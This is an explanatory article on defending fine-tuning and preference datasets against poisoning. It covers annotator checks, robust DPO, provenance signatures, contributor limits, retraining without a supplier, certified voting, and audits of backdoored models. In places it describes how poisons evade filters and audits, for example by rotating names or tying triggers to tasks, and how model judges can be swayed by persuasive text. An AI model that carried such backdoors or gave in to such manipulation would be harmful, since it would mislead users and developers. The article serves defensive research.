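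However, Sanderson's attacker could put the trigger into the prompts. Someone who only compares answers would have to rely on a trigger that users already write, such as a kettle maker's name, and receive enough prompts that contain it. Among 10,000 contractors who can't choose their conversations, few would see 100 prompts about the same kettle maker.

### Checking the annotators

A company can test annotators by mixing in questions whose right answers it already knows. Someone who clicks at random will get about half of them wrong. A vandal who flips a fifth of all labels at random has about a 1% chance of getting 20 such questions right. But a contractor who cheats only on one topic, such as kettles, will pass unless the test includes questions on that topic. The test questions also need clear answers, so they can't cover close calls.

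Another test is to show annotators the same item twice and see whether they give the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this, along with changing the wording or the order of the answers. In the two datasets they analysed, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. So a company that removes inconsistent annotators also changes what its model will learn, and should check that it prefers the result. Passing the test doesn't show that an annotator is honest, either. An annotator who consistently misunderstands "helpful" will pass, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, and so would one who always favours Norvane.

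Having several people label each pair is a stronger defence because it limits each person's influence. Suppose each honest annotator picks the more popular answer about 75% of the time, as an agreement rate of 63% roughly implies. With one label per pair, a dishonest annotator decides the outcome every time. With three labels and a majority vote, they need at least one of two honest colleagues to choose the same answer, which happens 43% of the time. With five labels, they succeed 25% of the time.

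Each additional label adds to the cost, and the protection is weakest on close calls. If honest annotators are equally likely to choose either option, one dishonest annotator among three gets the majority result the attacker wants 75% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack. Repetition also depends on annotators acting independently, so it would do little against an intruder who edits the final dataset or contractors who work together.

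Some companies replace the annotators with a model, as OpenBMB did for UltraFeedback. This removes the risk of a dishonest contractor but introduces other weaknesses. Wu tested 15 models as judges. When the models were calmly and falsely told that they had preferred the other answer, nine almost always corrected the claim. When they were told instead that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. A developer who uses a model as a judge therefore has to control all of its input, including any text in the answers meant to sway the verdict.

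### Training that tolerates flipped labels

Developers can also try to limit the effect of false labels without finding them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) write in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that most earlier methods of this kind address random errors, or preferences that differ between training and use. They propose a method for labels that an attacker has chosen. The developer guesses the largest number of labels an attacker could have flipped, *K*, then removes the *K* pairs whose labels would matter most if flipped. Another version keeps every pair but gives the influential ones less weight.

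The method calculates a pair's influence from how much its two answers differ. Flipping the label doesn't change that difference, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't hide a pair from the method. Removing 100 of 50,000 pairs would take away only 0.2% of the company's data, though those pairs might be unusually informative.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can push training away from what clean data would have produced. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the pairs' influences in descending order and *N* is the number of pairs, the simplest form of that limit is

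(*s*₁ + … + *s*_*K* + *K* *s*_(*K*+1)) / *N* + *K* *s*_(*K*+1) / (*N* − *K*)

Ordinary DPO has a smaller worst case, (*s*₁ + … + *s*_*K*) / *N*. The proof therefore bounds the damage but does not establish that removing pairs is better than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues warn that their guarantee cannot be used to rank the methods. In their experiments, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the most influential pairs.

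Yang's method may not work on the most damaging swaps in Wu's results, which were on pairs that a reward model scored almost equally. The two answers in such a pair may differ a lot or hardly at all in the features that the method compares. Nobody seems to have tested it on those swaps.

### Rewards that a program checks

Developers can do without preference labels for some tasks, such as the checkable problems in the last stage of Olmo 3's training. A program compares the model's final number in a mathematics problem with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the result becomes the reward. A dishonest contractor therefore has no label to flip, and an auditor can rerun the program and get the same result.

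The source of the reward matters more here than the training algorithm. Sanderson and colleagues do not test GRPO, a popular method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same problem, because they consider it robust to poisoned preference data under their assumptions. But flipped labels could still affect GRPO if a developer took its scores from a reward model trained on people's preferences.

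Someone also has to supply the problems, correct answers and tests. A contractor who writes a test that accepts insecure code could reward the model for writing it. This is easier to prove than a biased preference, because a second programmer can show that the test passes code it should reject. But a program can't judge whether advice is kind or a kettle recommendation is fair, so developers still depend on someone's preferences for those qualities.

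## Tracing, retraining and testing the model

The company's readers and filters may both miss a poison, but a small dataset from known suppliers allows other checks that work even if nobody can tell a poisoned example from a clean one. The company can record who supplied each example, limit how much any one person supplies, retrain the model without a suspect supplier, or train several models and combine their outputs by vote. These checks are the best argument for curated data, because most are impractical for a web corpus.

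### Recording who supplied what

Provenance is the record of who or what produced an example and how it reached the dataset. Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures are two standard tools for protecting this record. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. A signature links that code to the holder of a secret key, so nobody else can forge the signature.

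The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends both tools, including for fine-tuning and preference data. Owners should sign the original data, and anyone who changes it should sign the new version. The log of changes should be append-only, so people can add entries but can't rewrite old ones. If the database fails a certificate check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and investigate.

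Signatures would catch the label swaps that Wu's participants mostly missed, because an altered label would no longer match the annotator's signature. A computer can check 50,000 signatures in seconds.

Good records also make it more useful to find a few poisons. If a reviewer finds three and uses the records to trace them all to one contractor who supplied 500 examples, the company can discard all 500 and lose only 1% of its data. If 100 contractors each supplied the same number of examples, three unrelated errors would all come from the same person only about once in 10,000 times, although one very careless contractor could produce the same pattern.

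However, a record of who wrote each example can be accurate and still include 100 poisons that a dishonest contractor wrote and signed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance updated in March 2026, warns that hashes and signatures only compare data with the version its source published, so they cannot detect earlier changes. The record can also list the wrong author, as when a contractor submits a chatbot's work as their own.

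Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each synthetic example, mainly to guard against subliminal learning. They also want developers to log every filter and edit applied to the data, so that investigators can trace where a poison entered the data. They think researchers still need to develop ways for outside companies to prove that the data they sell is sound.

### Limiting each contributor

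If each contributor may supply at most *c* examples and an attacker controls *a* contributors, there can be at most *a* × *c* poisons, however well the attacker hides them.

By Souly's fitted equation, a single dishonest contributor to the company's dataset would have a success rate of about 8% with a limit of 10 examples per contributor, 50% with a limit of 20 and 80% with a limit of 33. A limit of 500 would give no protection. But with a limit of 10, the company would need 5,000 contributors to collect 50,000 examples, and it could hardly get to know that many people. An attacker might also sign up under several names, so the limit works only if the company verifies identities. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls this kind of diligence "Know Your Supplier", a phrase borrowed from banking.

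Sun's poisoned poems showed that even 10 examples can be too many. The company could make such an attack harder by assigning topics at random, so that a contractor who writes 500 examples gets only a few poems or kettle questions. This wouldn't stop a contractor who can work a trigger phrase into an answer on any topic.

Developers have no comparable limit for web text, because they rarely know who wrote it. For captioned images, the NSA suggests trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, which costs more but is still possible.

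### Retraining without one supplier

Suppose ten suppliers each provided 5,000 of the company's examples, and customers complain that the model keeps recommending Norvane kettles. The company tests the model on kettle questions, and it recommends Norvane 80% of the time. The company then trains ten new models, each without one supplier's data. Nine still recommend Norvane about 80% of the time, but the one trained without the seventh supplier's data does so only 5% of the time. The company has now traced the behaviour to that supplier's data without identifying any of the poisoned examples.

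The earlier estimate for Olmo 3, about 36 cents of computation per million training tokens, gives a rough idea of the cost. The figures in the table are for a 32-billion-parameter model, one pass over the data and ten retrainings that each leave out a tenth of the data.

| Data | Tokens in ten retrainings | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company's dataset | 135 million | $50 |
| Olmo 3, all post-training data | 405 billion | $145,000 |
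| Olmo 3, 32-billion-parameter pretraining run | 49.5 trillion | $18 million |

In practice, the company would pay more than $50, since it would probably make several passes and rent computers by the hour, but the cost would still be trivial. A laboratory could afford to repeat its post-training, although reinforcement learning would raise the cost because the model has to write new answers each time. Repeating the pretraining run ten times would take over a year on the same machines, and web text doesn't come from ten suppliers anyway.

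The result shows the source of a behaviour but not the supplier's intent. For example, the seventh supplier might have written all the kettle examples and simply liked Norvane.

Leaving out one supplier at a time also fails if the attacker uses two. If each provides 50 poisons, removing either supplier leaves 50, and by Souly's equation the attack would still succeed about 85% of the time, so all ten retrained models would look equally bad. The company could instead train on each supplier's data separately, mixed with clean examples it wrote itself. The clean examples matter because some poisons do very little on their own, as Clarke and colleagues found.

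Small effects are harder to trace, because two models trained on the same data can differ slightly by chance. With 50 test questions per model, a drop from 20% to 14% could easily be due to chance. The company would need many more questions and probably several training runs per supplier.

If no customer had complained, the company could have given all ten models the same prompts and looked for one that answered differently from the rest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends something similar, training models on different datasets or subsets and comparing their performance and consistency, but it accepts that the extra work may not be practical for lower-risk systems. A different answer also wouldn't prove an attack, because suppliers with different specialities would produce different models anyway. And if a backdoor has a secret trigger, all ten models will probably behave normally,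 because the test prompts won't contain it.

NIST describes an older method, called Region of Non-Interest, that tests examples one at a time and rejects any that make the model less accurate when added to the training data. Testing all 50,000 of the company's examples would take 50,000 training runs, at about $5 each, and the method would miss any backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

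### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited number of poisons can't change the result. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes one called Deep Partition Aggregation. The developer divides the dataset into parts that share no examples, trains a separate classifier on each part, and takes a vote. An added poison goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has *A* votes and the runner-up has *B*, the result is safe as long as

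number of poisons < (*A* − *B*) / 2

Suppose the company is training a model to sort reviews, and it divides the 50,000 examples into 50 parts of 1,000. For one review, 41 classifiers vote "positive" and 9 vote "negative". Half the gap is 16, so 15 poisons can't change the result, whatever they contain. In the worst case, they would flip 15 votes and leave a majority of 26 to 24.

Even a unanimous vote of 50 classifiers is safe against only 24 poisons. To guarantee a result against 100, the company would need at least 201 classifiers that all agree, each trained on about 250 examples, and such small training sets might make them poor classifiers. The 2022 paper's method, Finite Aggregation, uses overlapping parts to get a better guarantee from parts of the same average size. Still, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), voting methods can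 require thousands of models, all of which have to run for every prediction, and thousands of times as much data as a single classifier needs.

The company could use provenance records to avoid this, by keeping all of each supplier's examples in the same part. Each supplier then controls only one vote, no matter how many poisons it sends. With ten suppliers and a vote of 9 to 1, up to three suppliers could be dishonest without changing the result. This only works if each supplier covers every task, because a model's vote is unreliable on tasks it wasn't trained on.

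Voting is harder to apply to written answers, because two models may give the same advice in different words and their votes then won't match. Developers can have the models vote on each token instead, but each token affects all the later ones, so an attacker who changes one early token may change the rest of the answer.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests token-by-token voting among 20 models based on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. An attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data to make the model bring up a chosen subject. With Donald Trump as the subject, the attack succeeded 47.0% of the time against a single model and 1.86% of the time against the 20 voting together. For Starbucks, the rate fell from 37.1% to 2.97%. These rates are measured, not guaranteed, and the paper describes its guarantees as conservative.

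The vote worked even though 10% poisoning would normally put poisons in all 20 parts, far more parts than a proof of this kind can cover. One likely reason is that dividing the data also divides the poisons. If the company split its dataset into 20 parts, each would contain about 5 of the 100 poisons, and Souly's equation predicts a success rate of about 2% for each model. The attacker would need roughly 600 poisons in total to get the usual 30 or so into each part. So if the number of poisons matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for triggered backdoors, splitting the data should work much better than the proof guarantees.

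The company would have to run 20 models to produce each answer, and each model would have learned from only 2,500 examples.

### Questioning the trained model

The company can also test the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried several kinds of audit on models poisoned with Phantom Transfer, whose training data had passed nearly every filter. The simplest was to ask questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and have GPT-5 check whether the answers seemed off. GPT-5 flagged the answers in 100% of tests on models with the plain attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model.

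With a false-alarm rate of 30%, any single result is weak evidence, but the company could repeat the test and compare its model with the base model. If ten tests are independent, a clean model would fail all ten only about six times in a million. The test also suited this attack unusually well, because the attack changes the model's preferences and the questions are about preferences. Questions about a model's favourite things would not reveal that it had been trained to write insecure code.

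Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. A third method, writing the start of an answer such as "My loyalty is to" and letting the model finish it, gave mixed results. Both direct questions and unfinished answers did much worse when the preference for Catholicism appeared only after a mention of Reagan, because the model otherwise seems mostly normal.

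*Localize-and-Detect* requires less advance knowledge. The auditor doesn't see the training data or know what the attacker planted, but can query both the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. The search begins with 141 candidate tasks, such as summarising a dialogue. For each task, the base model continues a set of prompts. Both models then read the same text and give their probabilities for each next token. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and *m* is their average, the difference at one position is

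½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The auditor averages the differences for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's answers, so a large difference doesn't prove an attack. The auditor therefore collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks and looks for a word or short phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

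This method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed had hardly worked. It found 45 of the 53 Llama attacks that succeeded. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models because that model had picked up the phrase "make sure" from harmless training data.

The audit depends heavily on the list of candidate tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean and identified the wrong task for the other eight. Rewording the test prompts so they no longer resembled the training instructions cut the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker. One attacker escaped detection by rotating among five names for the same thing, so no single name appeared often enough to be flagged. Attacks that planted "Birds"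 in poems usually escaped too, because the base model already wrote about birds.

The dataset's owner can avoid the first of these failures, since it knows which tasks it trained on and can list them all. It may also have a better model for comparison. When the researchers compared internal activations with those of clean models fine-tuned on the same task, the poisoned task was among the top three for all 108 Llama models, up from 73 with the standard method. A model retrained without the suspect supplier's data could serve as the clean one, if other suppliers covered the same task. But even given the right task, the search for repeated phrases caught only 64 of the 108.

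Banerjee and Aarne think that testing only a model's answers is unlikely to uncover backdoors, and that examining its internal workings can often do better. *Localize-and-Detect* gives only limited support for this. Without the clean models, comparing internal activations put the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 models.

The paper also reports results for an existing auditing tool that looks for trigger phrases in text a model has memorised. It flagged two of four models with explicit triggers, but none of 18 whose poisons were tied to a task. An owner who runs only one kind of audit may therefore miss other kinds of attack.

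### Finding out what the data teaches

Some methods look for unwanted lessons in the data before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of simpler features. Many of these features match concepts people can name. Statistical tests then identify which features are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. The developer gets a list of what the preference data rewards, such as flattery or heavy formatting, and decides what the model should not learn.

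This process revealed that training on Dolci, the open preference data from the Olmo 3 project, made a model easier to trick into ignoring its safety rules. The process didn't require anyone to suspect a particular example or an attacker.

To remove an unwanted concept, a developer can delete the examples that teach it or change the reward. If *r* is the original reward for an answer and *s* measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept, the new reward is

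*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Another option, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction, and tends not to show it once the instruction is gone.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these corrections by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of both the instruction data and the preference data for a Llama model. The corrections greatly reduced most of the traits, though deleting individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits. However, the researchers knew which trait they had planted, and 5% of the company's dataset would be 2,500 examples. A statistical test that compares averages over the whole dataset could easily miss a pattern in 100 examples.

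Other researchers compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which Draganov and colleagues suggest as a promising defence against attacks like theirs. However, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour, and finds that how clearly the behaviour shows up inside a model depends on the training method, how the researchers generated the data and which model they use for comparison. A method that works on a laboratory's test models may therefore fail on a real attack.

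### What official guidance asks for

Current official guidance covers most of the simpler measures. Besides signatures and logs, the NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection, regular audits of training data and combining several models. They also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data, although this would not rule out a new attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance the NSA and six other foreign agencies co-signed, advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until automated tests have checked it.

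Souly's experiments showed that adding clean data hardly weakens a triggered backdoor. The NSA's earlier guidance suggests doing this when there are few poisons, so that the clean data outnumbers them and the model "forgets" them.

NIST's 2025 guide to attacks and defences recommends access controls and provenance records too, but notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. NIST is working on more specific security controls, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. As of October 2026, the part for AI developers was still only a proposed use case.

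There is little public evidence of how much of this developers do. The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's data with source labels, which is a partial provenance record, but a label such as "Hardcoded" doesn't identify who wrote the examples. Banerjee and Aarne believe many of the stronger measures slow developers down enough to prevent companies from adopting them. They don't give figures, and there seems to be no survey of how many companies sign their fine-tuning data or retrain without a supplier's data. The delay is a serious obstacle for a laboratory that changes its datasets every day, but much less of one for a company that fine-tunes a model on 50,000 examples a few times a year.
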